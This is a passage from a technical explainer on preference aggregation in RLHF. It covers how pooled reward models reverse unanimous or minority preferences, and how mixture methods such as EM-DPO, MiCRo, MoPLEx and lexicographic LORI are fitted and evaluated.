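A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, even if every annotator compares every pair.

Ge and colleagues use six responses in their proof, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. In the following example, two thirds of the annotators weight the two features by (1, 4) and one third by (−1, 0). Each annotator always picks the response they prefer.

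| Response | Features | Utility to the two thirds | Utility to the one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted model gives C the higher reward. The best-fitting weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, and D would get a higher reward than C only if the second weight were more than twice the first. C and D have such similar features that their comparison adds about the same amount to the loss whichever way the model ranks them. The other five pairs determine the weights, and the annotators disagree about all five.

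Averaging the two groups' true weights would give (1/3, 8/3), which ranks D above C, as the proof about exact averaging guarantees. So this failure belongs to pooling. (The proof by Ge and colleagues contains a slip, in that one group's weights don't produce the ranking it is supposed to have. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that this is correctable, and putting more weight on the second feature does the job.)

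A completely flexible reward model that sees all pairs equally often does not reverse a unanimous preference, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that a moderately flexible one can. They construct data that cause this reversal for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights.

They also found that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The differences in the table above are far from equal in length. Even with such ideal data, the fit can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

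The reversed pair in the example differs by 0.002, which no user would notice, but Nasipuri and colleagues found violations in Machine Deliberation, a real dataset with several annotators. Their method for fitting a linear reward reduced the total by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, but this total combines reversed unanimous preferences with reversed majority ones. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which case no reward function can satisfy them all.

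### Measuring the conflict inside a pooled dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning (DPL) in the same 2023 paper as the jailbreak experiment described earlier. DPL can detect a conflict between pooled objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when nobody recorded which one an annotator was using.

A DPL model predicts a range of possible utilities for each response. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that annotators prefer A to B is

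P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that annotators will pick A 92% of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. The model can therefore explain inconsistent choices by widening the ranges of the particular responses involved. Another version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of utility values.

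To measure conflict in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' mean utilities. A low r² means that much of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, r² was lower for the combined data than for either dataset alone in both versions.

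The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its mean, so that a response some annotators might strongly reject would lose out:

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal version, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal version, scored by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
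| DPL, list version, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, list version, scored by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since the DPL models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. Even the best DPL model scored the harmful answer higher more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness, though that model couldn't be used to judge helpfulness.

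DPL can't replace a mixture of reward functions. It draws the utilities of A and B independently, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the same people who dislike B. It can flag a response as controversial, but it can't identify the groups that disagree about it.

### What a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to put a lower bound on the damage that a single reward does to one group. They assume linear rewards and suppose that group u makes up a share η(u) of the population. If φ* is the parameter vector of the pooled reward and φ_u* is the group's own, their Lemma 1 states that

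‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here D is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and ε measures how unusual the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. The pooled probabilities are an average that gives group u weight η(u), so they must lie at least ε(1 − η(u)) from the group's own. Since choice probabilities change only gradually with the parameters, the pooled parameters must also differ from the group's, and the guaranteed difference is largest for small groups with unusual choices.

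Their Theorem 1 carries this over to the trained policy. The alignment gap is the difference between what group u would get from a policy trained on its own reward and what it gets from the shared one, with the KL penalty included in both. The bound is

gap ≥ λ ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L D²)

where λ describes how varied the features are and L is a smoothness constant. The exponent looks wrong. In their proof sketch, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap by the square of the reward mismatch, and squaring Lemma 1 gives ε²(1 − η(u))². For small disagreements that is a much weaker bound, and a more plausible one, because a small step away from the best policy costs very little.

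The gap equals β · KL(π ‖ π_u), where π is the shared policy and π_u is the one the group would have chosen. In the 60/40 example with β = 1, where 77% of the shared policy's answers are blunt, the gap is 4.1 for the minority and 0.85 for the majority.

If two groups have different best policies, any shared policy falls short of the best one for at least one group. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem about this gap an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but the policy that their own method produces has the same gap. The gap results from sharing a chatbot, and it doesn't show that a different reward would produce a better shared policy.

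Training on a single reward can neglect a minority's preferences even when they are compatible with the majority's. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review would have suited both. The researchers got such reviews when they instead trained the model for whichever group was worst off.

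A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. The researchers changed the ratio of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
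| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the damage happened between group ratios of 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, much as a small majority decides the outcome in the linear example. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could miss the damage, because accuracy weighted by the groups' actual sizes is 68.9% at 10 to 1, slightly better than with equal groups.

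The trained chatbots showed a similar pattern. For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared the chatbot with the original Tulu2-7B from the minority's point of view. Chatbots trained on equal groups won 52% to 54% of these comparisons, while those trained with a 10-to-1 majority won 45% to 46%. With only 50 prompts per test, a single drop of that size could be chance, but it occurred in all three pairs. Because GPT-4 was both the annotator and the judge, the results are weak evidence of how real minorities differ from majorities.

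### Newer tests

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, also found a gap between groups when they trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on two datasets with deliberately unequal groups. In DSP, where three minority types each made up 5% of users, the model predicted the majority types' choices 78.8% of the time and the minority types' choices 31.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. In Personal-LLM, the figures were 87.9% and 56.7%, but there the researchers had defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support, so a model of the whole population was bound to predict them badly.

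Zhao and colleagues then trained specialised models for the groups and used them to train a single model that also received each user's identifier and history. Accuracy for the DSP minorities rose to 74.5%, while the majority stayed at 78.7%. The majority's accuracy evidently didn't depend on lower accuracy for the minorities; the standard model just lacked information about who was choosing.

(A much smaller simulation by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, found accuracies between 40% and 56% for three groups. It used a simple logistic regression and 971 comparisons, and a model that scores 46.9% overall on two-way choices has probably learned very little about anyone.)

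Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the helpful-versus-harmless comparison with 54 reward models. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. These are all small models, and GPT-2 is an old one. The mixed model got right 62% of the harmlessness items and 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialised model got right. This is a demanding measure, because at least one of two specialists with opposite habits will get most items right, and no single model could match both.

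Their accuracy figures give a more balanced picture:

| Task | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a refusal to a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Prefer a refusal to an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, requests that deserve a refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe requests that deserve an answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

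Mixing the objectives seriously hurt performance on dangerous requests, but it helped on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming. One specialist nearly always preferred refusing and the other nearly always preferred answering, so each was right about half the time across the two kinds of request. The mixed model averaged 75%.

### When averaging is harmless

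The XSTest result illustrates one favourable case. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as general policies, but the prompt often makes it clear which should take priority. A flexible reward model can learn to favour an answer to one prompt and a refusal to another, without averaging the two objectives. This fails when the information needed to decide is disguised, as in a jailbreak, or when it concerns the person and is not in the prompt.

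Averaging also does little harm when one response can satisfy people who want different things. If one person wants brevity and another wants cheerfulness, a response can be both brief and cheerful, and exact averaging will produce one as long as both preferences have positive weight. The GPT-2 experiment shows that an actual training run may still neglect the less common preference, so it is worth measuring each one separately.

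Averaging directly conflicting objectives can be harmless if people dislike the extremes more than the compromise, as with the squared losses above. A developer can't infer this from comparisons alone, because consistent choices don't reveal the shape of anyone's utility. The developer would learn more by asking people to rate the compromise itself, or to choose between it and a coin toss over the two extremes.

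## How is a mixture of reward functions fitted?

Fitting a mixture means finding the K reward functions and the population shares w_k that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula for that probability depends on whether the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

Let p_k(c) = σ(r_k(winner) − r_k(loser)) be the probability that component k gives to a recorded choice c. With panel data, each annotator has one type and keeps it, so the likelihood is

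L = Π_i Σ_k w_k Π_j p_k(c_ij)

where c_ij is the j-th choice of annotator i. The formula multiplies all of a person's choices together under each component, and only then averages over the components. With anonymous data, the usual model draws a fresh component for every comparison:

L = Π_c Σ_k w_k p_k(c)

Suppose an annotator makes three choices. Component 1 assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, component 2 assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the two components have equal weights. The panel likelihood is half of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 plus half of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.198. Under the anonymous model, each choice has an average probability of 0.55, so the likelihood of all three is 0.55³, or about 0.166. The panel likelihood is higher because component 1 fits all three choices well, while the anonymous model treats the choices as if they came from three different, unrelated annotators.

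The anonymous likelihood depends on the components only through the pooled rates Σ_k w_k p_k, so different components with the same pooled rates fit equally well. Drawing a new component for each comparison can still be the better model when one person applies different criteria to different prompts, so a developer might choose it even when annotator identifiers are available.

### One round of EM

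Expectation–maximization (EM) fits the mixture by starting with a guess and alternating between two steps, each of which is easy if the other's result is known. One step uses the current reward models to estimate which type each person belongs to, and the other uses those estimates to fit an ordinary reward model for each type.

The E-step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that annotator i belongs to component k:

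γ_ik = w_k Π_j p_k(c_ij) / Σ_l w_l Π_j p_l(c_ij)

The annotator in the example belongs to component 1 with probability 0.168/0.198, or 0.85. Equivalently, her three choices favour component 1 by factors of 2.67, 1.75 and 1.2, which multiply to odds of 5.6 to 1, or 85%. Under the anonymous model, the same choices belong to component 1 with probabilities of 0.73, 0.64 and 0.55. The last choice is nearly uninformative alone, but with panel data, the other two help to classify it.

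The M-step then updates the shares and the reward functions. Each new share w_k is the average of γ_ik over the annotators. Each component is a reward model trained on everyone's choices, with annotator i's choices weighted by γ_ik, so it maximises

Σ_i γ_ik Σ_j log p_k(c_ij)

A numerical example of the refit uses two more annotators, Ben and Cora, who judged the same three pairs as Ana. Ben disagreed with Ana on all three. Cora agreed with Ana on the first two and with Ben on the third.

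| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of component 1, first E-step | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Probability of component 1, second E-step | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

After the first E-step, component 1's share becomes the average of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.79, which is 0.58. Ana and Cora chose the same response on the first pair, and together they account for 1.64 of component 1's total weight of 1.74. If the model can give each pair its own reward gap, the probability component 1 assigns to that response rises from 80% to 94%, and its reward gap doubles from 1.39 to 2.77. On the third pair, where Cora sided with Ben, the probability it assigns to Ana's choice falls from 60% to 49%.

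This round raises the likelihood of all nine choices from 0.0033 to 0.0141. An exact round of EM never lowers the likelihood, so the developer can repeat the two steps until the likelihood stops rising. With a neural network, the M-step is usually a limited amount of gradient training, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The probabilities in the second row of the table are much closer to 0 or 1 than those in the first, although the annotators made no new choices. The probabilities moved because EM adjusted each component to fit the annotators it had already assigned there. Three annotators are too few to establish that two types exist, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 are poor evidence of real groups.

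### Hard and soft assignment

The version above uses soft assignment, in which every annotator contributes to every component. Hard assignment puts each annotator entirely in the component that best fits their preferences, so Ana and Cora would go to component 1 and Ben to component 2.

Hard assignment takes less compute, since each choice trains one reward model instead of K, but it treats a 51% guess as a certainty, which tends to exaggerate the differences between components. In the example, component 1 would contain only people who made the same choice on the first pair, and the best-fitting reward gap for that pair would be infinite unless large rewards were penalized.

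The difference between the two methods matters most when annotators have made only a few choices, because with enough choices per person the methods nearly agree. For example, ten choices that each favour a component by a factor of 1.5 give that component odds of 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

### Bad starts, local optima and collapse

EM needs a starting guess in which the components differ. If they start out identical, they fit every annotator's preferences equally well, so the E-step gives every annotator the same component probabilities. The M-step then trains every component on the same weighted data, so the components stay identical and the mixture is equivalent to a single reward model. In practice, small random differences between networks may break the tie, but then what the components come to represent depends on chance.

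A poor starting guess can lead to a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit although a very different solution would be better. Suppose annotators disagree about both length and warmth, and the developer fits two components. If the starting guess separates people by length, each component will include both people who like warm answers and people who don't. Moving any one person may then make the fit worse, even if separating everyone by warmth would have given a higher likelihood. Developers usually guard against this by running EM from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. If the runs produce very different groups with similar likelihoods, the developer has little reason to trust any one grouping.

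Components can also collapse. One that starts slightly better is assigned more annotators, gets more training data and improves further, while another's share shrinks towards zero. Under hard assignment, a component that loses all its annotators has no training data. The opposite failure is a component that fits only a few unusual annotators. Its rewards can grow without limit as it approaches a perfect fit to those few people, although the likelihood stays finite because each choice has a probability of at most 1.

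### From demonstrations to language models

The method predates chatbots and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour, such as the routes they drive, and infers the reward function behind it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the EM version to Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who in 2011 clustered recorded behaviour by the reward function that best explained it. Their M-step used gradient ascent to find each cluster's reward function. Other researchers soon built Bayesian versions, some of which also inferred the number of clusters. Later work applied EM to students' learning behaviour, described by 17 discrete features. Most of these methods couldn't handle large continuous problems.

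Neural networks eased that restriction. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained one shared network to extract features, with a small separate network for each intention. In the same year, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, by Myers and colleagues, fitted mixtures to rankings instead of demonstrations. Language-model researchers have kept much of this design but replaced the demonstrations with comparisons between responses.

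### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues begin their MaxMin-RLHF method with hard-assignment EM. The developer chooses the number of groups and supplies a pretrained reward model for each, along with comparisons labelled with annotator identifiers. For each annotator, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each reward model gives to their choices, and assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons and repeats both steps until convergence. A second stage uses the resulting rewards to train a policy for whichever group is worst off.

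The assignment rule leaves out the group shares w_k. Suppose the majority outnumbers the minority by 10 to 1, and an annotator's choices are twice as probable under the minority's reward model. By Bayes' rule, the annotator has only a 17% chance of belonging to the minority, but the algorithm assigns them to it. With few choices per annotator, the minority's reward model could therefore be trained largely on the choices of misassigned majority members.

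Chakraborty and colleagues tested the clustering, again using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. Each of three experiments combined 30 training users from one group with 30 from another. In one experiment, one group wanted answers suited to a primary-school pupil and the other wanted answers suited to a PhD student. The groups in another experiment wanted either concise or very informative answers, and those in the last wanted either a friendly or an unfriendly tone. By the fourth round, the algorithm had put every user in the right group.

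This was a very easy clustering problem. The groups were equal in size, the algorithm used the correct number of groups, and GPT-4 followed one of two opposite instructions throughout. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but real annotators seldom differ so clearly.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine soft EM with DPO. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a separate policy π_k for each type. As in ordinary DPO, each policy implies a set of reward gaps, so the probability of a recorded choice under type k is

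p_k = σ(β [log(π_k(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π_k(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

The algorithm then follows the panel version of EM:

1. Start with K policies and equal shares.
2. For each annotator, multiply the probabilities of their choices under each policy and apply Bayes' rule to get γ_ik.
3. Set each share to the average of γ_ik.
4. Train each policy by DPO on the whole dataset, weighting annotator i's comparisons by γ_ik.
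5. Repeat from step 2. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

The method produces K policies and, for each annotator, a set of membership probabilities. If the policies share no parameters, step 4 consists of K separate training runs. The method also works when annotators pick from three or more responses, with a softmax replacing σ.

As listed, the algorithm starts with K identical copies of the original chatbot, which is the bad start described above. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using K-means, a standard clustering method, to make the first assignment. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point.

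They also assume that every type is equally likely to receive any given prompt, so the probability of the prompt cancels out of Bayes' rule. The assumption is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but it fails when annotators write their own, as the medical experts mentioned earlier do. Their niche questions are evidence of their type that the formula doesn't use.

The main test of the clustering used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions and national poll results. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each user answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's poll results. For example, a simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The researchers paired each answer with a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected answer,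 producing 48,000 comparisons in total.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and compared EM-DPO with three alternatives. The first was a single DPO model. The second used K-means to group users by numerical representations of their preferred answers, then trained a DPO model for each group. The third had access to every user's true country. For each country, the researchers reported the results of the best policy in the set. The margin is the average difference between a policy's implicit reward for the chosen answer and its implicit reward for the rejected one.

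| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Mean accuracy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 1.03 |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 1.11 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% | 1.38 |
| DPO with true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 1.11 |

On average, EM-DPO is half a point more accurate than the single model, but it is less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers list 256 evaluation examples among their settings, which would give each accuracy figure a standard error of nearly three points. Even the models that use the true countries gain only one point, so there was little improvement for any clustering method to find.

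EM-DPO does have clearly larger margins, even compared with the models with the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within countries. That is possible, but a larger margin at the same accuracy means that the policy is more confident without being right more often. They don't report how many users EM-DPO grouped with others from the same country, which would have been a more direct test.

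The setup also favours EM-DPO because it picks the best policy for each country, which helps a method with more policies to choose from. EM-DPO had four groups, while the K-means baseline had only two. The test questions were rewordings of the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned types predict opinions on new topics.

### MiCRo

Shen and colleagues take the other approach, a fresh draw for every comparison. In MiCRo, the shares depend on the prompt:

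P(A over B | x) = Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

The weights f_k(x) come from a small network called the router, so they can differ between prompts even though the dataset has no annotator identifiers. The K reward functions are linear layers, or heads, on top of a frozen reward model with three billion parameters. Only the heads and the router need training.

The first stage trains both by gradient descent on the loss

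−(1/n) Σ log Σ_k f_k(x) p_k + α (1/n) Σ Σ_k f_k(x) log f_k(x)

where the outer sums run over the n comparisons. The first part is the usual log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Although MiCRo has no separate E-step, the gradient of this part weights each head by its Bayesian probability of having produced the choice, as soft EM would with one comparison at a time.

The second part is an entropy regularizer, meant to stop one head from dominating. It is lowest when the router gives every head the same weight. With two heads and Shen and colleagues' setting of α = 0.5, moving from weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.18 to the loss per comparison. The move therefore lowers the total loss only if it raises the probability of the recorded choice by more than about 20%, for instance from 0.60 to above 0.72. The regularizer also pulls the router towards equal weights on prompts that call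 for only one criterion.

In the second stage the heads stay fixed, and the router learns to use extra context c, such as a note that the user wants easy-to-follow instructions. Shen and colleagues use the Hedge algorithm, a method for combining the predictions of several experts, with each head as an expert. A head's loss L_k on a labelled comparison is −log p_k. Hedge multiplies the head's current weight by e^(−L_k/τ), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The router then learns to predict the new weights from the prompt and the context.

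When τ = 1, e^(−L_k) equals p_k, so Hedge gives the same weights as Bayes' rule. Two equally weighted heads that assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to a choice end up with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. But Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower, which raises the ratio of probabilities to at least the thousandth power. Even probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50 then produce odds of hundreds of millions to one. In effect, the head that assigns the highest probability to the choice gets all the weight for that comparison, however small its lead, and the router learns how often this happens for each head in a given context.

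### What MiCRo's heads learned

The experiments used two datasets, HelpSteer2, with ratings for five qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR, with nine criteria such as clarity and humour. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons in which the higher-rated response won on each criterion. They left out ties and removed training pairs in which the same response won on every criterion, then pooled the remaining comparisons without the criterion labels. The conflicts in this data are therefore between criteria, and the heads may not resemble the preferences of any group of people.

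On RPR, the ten heads specialised sharply. These are the results for three of them and for a single reward model trained on the same data:

| Criterion | Single model | Head 4 | Head 8 | Head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47.2% | 100.0% | 28.3% | 92.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3% | 95.8% | 31.0% | 87.3% |
| Creativity | 68.1% | 33.3% | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Humour | 88.1% | 34.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

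Heads 3 and 10 resemble head 4, most of the others resemble head 8, and head 9 is somewhere in between. The heads seem to reflect one broad conflict, between clear, factual answers and creative ones, rather than nine separate criteria.

When the best head for each criterion makes the predictions, MiCRo's accuracy averages 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for the single model. MiCRo's figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best heads by their test results. With heads chosen the same way, MiCRo beat a mixture with fixed weights by only 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2 in relative terms, so most of the benefit came from having several heads, and less from letting the weights depend on the prompt.

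The second stage is a more realistic test, because the router has to choose the weights itself:

| Method | Extra information | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | None | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | None | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| HyRe, a reweighted ensemble | 16 labelled test examples per criterion | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| ARMO, a model with 8 billion parameters | Over 500,000 detailed labels | 71.1% | 84.0% |
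| MiCRo | 50 examples with context per criterion | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's heads, weighted by HyRe's method | 16 labelled test examples per criterion | 78.8% | 89.7% |

MiCRo did well with so few labels, and HyRe's reweighting worked much better with MiCRo's heads than with HyRe's own. But MiCRo's 16-point lead over the single model on RPR is misleading, because the single model had trained on deliberately contradictory comparisons without the examples that taught MiCRo's router what each context meant. With HelpSteer2 as the training set instead, the single model scored 77.5% on the same RPR test and MiCRo scored 81.3%, a lead of 3.8 points. With a large general dataset, they scored 80.0% and 81.1%, a lead of 1.1 points.

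The figure for fixed weights on RPR is also doubtful. The scores on all nine criteria are identical to those Shen and colleagues report elsewhere for a fixed mixture trained on HelpSteer2, which suggests a copying mistake. When they repeated the RPR experiment with a larger reward model, the fixed mixture scored 60.6%, the single model 62.2% and MiCRo 84.4%. On HelpSteer2, the larger version of MiCRo led the single model by less than a percentage point.

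### Rankings instead of pairs

Some datasets ask annotators to rank several responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. For the ranking A, B, C, the probability is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

A ranking of four responses contains three successive picks by the same person, so even without annotator identifiers, it helps EM in the same way Ana's three choices did.

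In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a mixture of these models by soft EM, assuming that each ranking comes from one hidden component. Each component is a small set of weights added to a shared language model. Because short rankings may not be enough to separate many components, the researchers lengthen them by generating extra responses and placing them below those the annotator ranked. To save computing time, they calculate exact rewards for only a few responses and estimate the others from gradients.

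They tested MoPLEx on UltraFeedback, where each ranking of four responses follows one of four criteria, and on Persona, where each comparison of two responses comes from one of 12 simulated profiles. Clustering accuracy is the share of rankings that the model assigns to the right criterion or profile:

| Method | Clusters, UltraFeedback | Clusters, Persona | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, Persona |
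|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

MoPLEx's 57.1% clustering accuracy on Persona can't come from the choices alone. Each pair of responses allows only two choices, so a rule that clusters by choice can assign that pair to at most two of the 12 profiles. If each profile is equally likely to have judged the pair, the rule can be right at most one time in six, or about 17%. The older methods are already near that limit. MoPLEx must be using information in the prompts or responses, which may differ between profiles. That could be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the method recovers people's types from their choices.

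This limit does not apply to the UltraFeedback result, because four responses can be ranked in 24 orders. There, removing the mixture from MoPLEx lowered ranking accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%, which is reasonable evidence that using several components helped. Removing the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%. Replacing Plackett–Luce with Bradley–Terry lowered it only to 71.6%, still 11 points above the best of the older Bradley–Terry mixtures, so much of MoPLEx's lead over those methods must come from something other than the ranking model.

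Li and colleagues prove that lengthening the rankings can make the components recoverable, but their proof assumes that generated responses sometimes rank first. Their procedure always ranks those responses last, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The ranking accuracies of all the mixtures also call for some caution, because Li and colleagues choose a component for each test ranking with a formula that uses the ranking itself. A deployed chatbot would have to choose before it knew what the person preferred.

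## How does LORI separate objectives, and how does it differ from a mixture?

LORI fits a ranked list of objectives, unlike the mixtures above. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with medical decisions. A doctor might first compare two cancer treatments by how well they preserve the patient's white blood cells, and look at tumour size only if the treatments are about equally safe.

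The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. A strict version would rarely use the second objective, because two treatments almost never have exactly the same effect on white blood cells. LORI therefore lets the decision-maker ignore small differences.

### A threshold for each objective

Each objective i has a reward function r_i, a threshold ε_i and a consistency parameter α_i. If d_i = r_i(A) − r_i(B), the three possible verdicts on that objective have these probabilities:

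P(A better on i) = σ(α_i (d_i − ε_i))

P(A worse on i) = σ(α_i (−d_i − ε_i))

P(no significant difference on i) = 1 − P(A better on i) − P(A worse on i)

When A's lead equals the threshold, the decision-maker has a 50% chance of judging A better. A larger α makes the verdicts more predictable. If the threshold is zero, the third verdict disappears and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Rao and Kupper proposed the same three-way rule in 1967 for judges who can't perceive small differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built it into DPO so that a language model could learn from ties. In LORI, a tie on one objective passes the decision to the next:

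P(A over B) = Σ_i P(A better on i) · Π_{j<i} P(no significant difference on j)

Suppose a chatbot's users care about accuracy first and friendliness second, and every α and ε is 1. Response X scores −0.6 on accuracy and 2 on friendliness, and response Y scores 0 on both.

| Objective | X better | X worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.168 | 0.401 | 0.431 |
| Friendliness | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.222 |

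The probability of choosing X is 0.168 + 0.431 × 0.731 = 0.483. The probability of choosing Y is 0.401 + 0.431 × 0.047 = 0.422. The remaining 0.095 is the probability that neither objective determines the choice.

Most datasets force a choice, so the 0.095 probability of a tie has to be divided between the two options. Hüyük and colleagues break ties at random when they simulate choices, but the likelihood in their paper omits this step. It therefore assigns some probability to ties, which never appear in forced-choice data, and this pushes the fit towards parameters that produce fewer of them. Adding half of the tie probability to each option would fix this.

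### Fitting the list

The loss is the usual sum of −log P(winner over loser) over the recorded choices. It is a smooth function of the rewards and thresholds, so gradient descent can adjust them all together, without an E-step to assign choices to components.

Changing one reward function has two effects on the predicted choices. It changes how often that objective favours each option, and it changes how often the decision gets past that objective to the ones below. A lower objective can learn only from pairs that the higher ones might leave tied, so if few pairs are close on accuracy, the data will contain little information about friendliness. (The paper's appendix has a stray 1 in the derivative of the third probability, which should simply be minus the sum of the other two derivatives.)

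LORI can learn the order of the objectives along with their reward functions, because swapping two functions in the list changes the predicted choices. In a mixture over types, swapping two components along with their shares doesn't change the predictions. Because order matters in LORI, it can also start with identical reward functions, as it did in the paper's healthcare experiments, whereas components that start identical in EM would stay identical. But gradient descent can still settle on a poor solution, and the cancer results below suggest that it sometimes did.

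### A mixture whose weights depend on the pair

LORI's formula can be rewritten to look like a mixture. Let w_i be the probability that objective i settles the comparison, and q_i the probability that it favours A if it does:

w_i(A, B) = [1 − P(no significant difference on i)] · Π_{j<i} P(no significant difference on j)

q_i(A, B) = P(A better on i) / [P(A better on i) + P(A worse on i)]

Then

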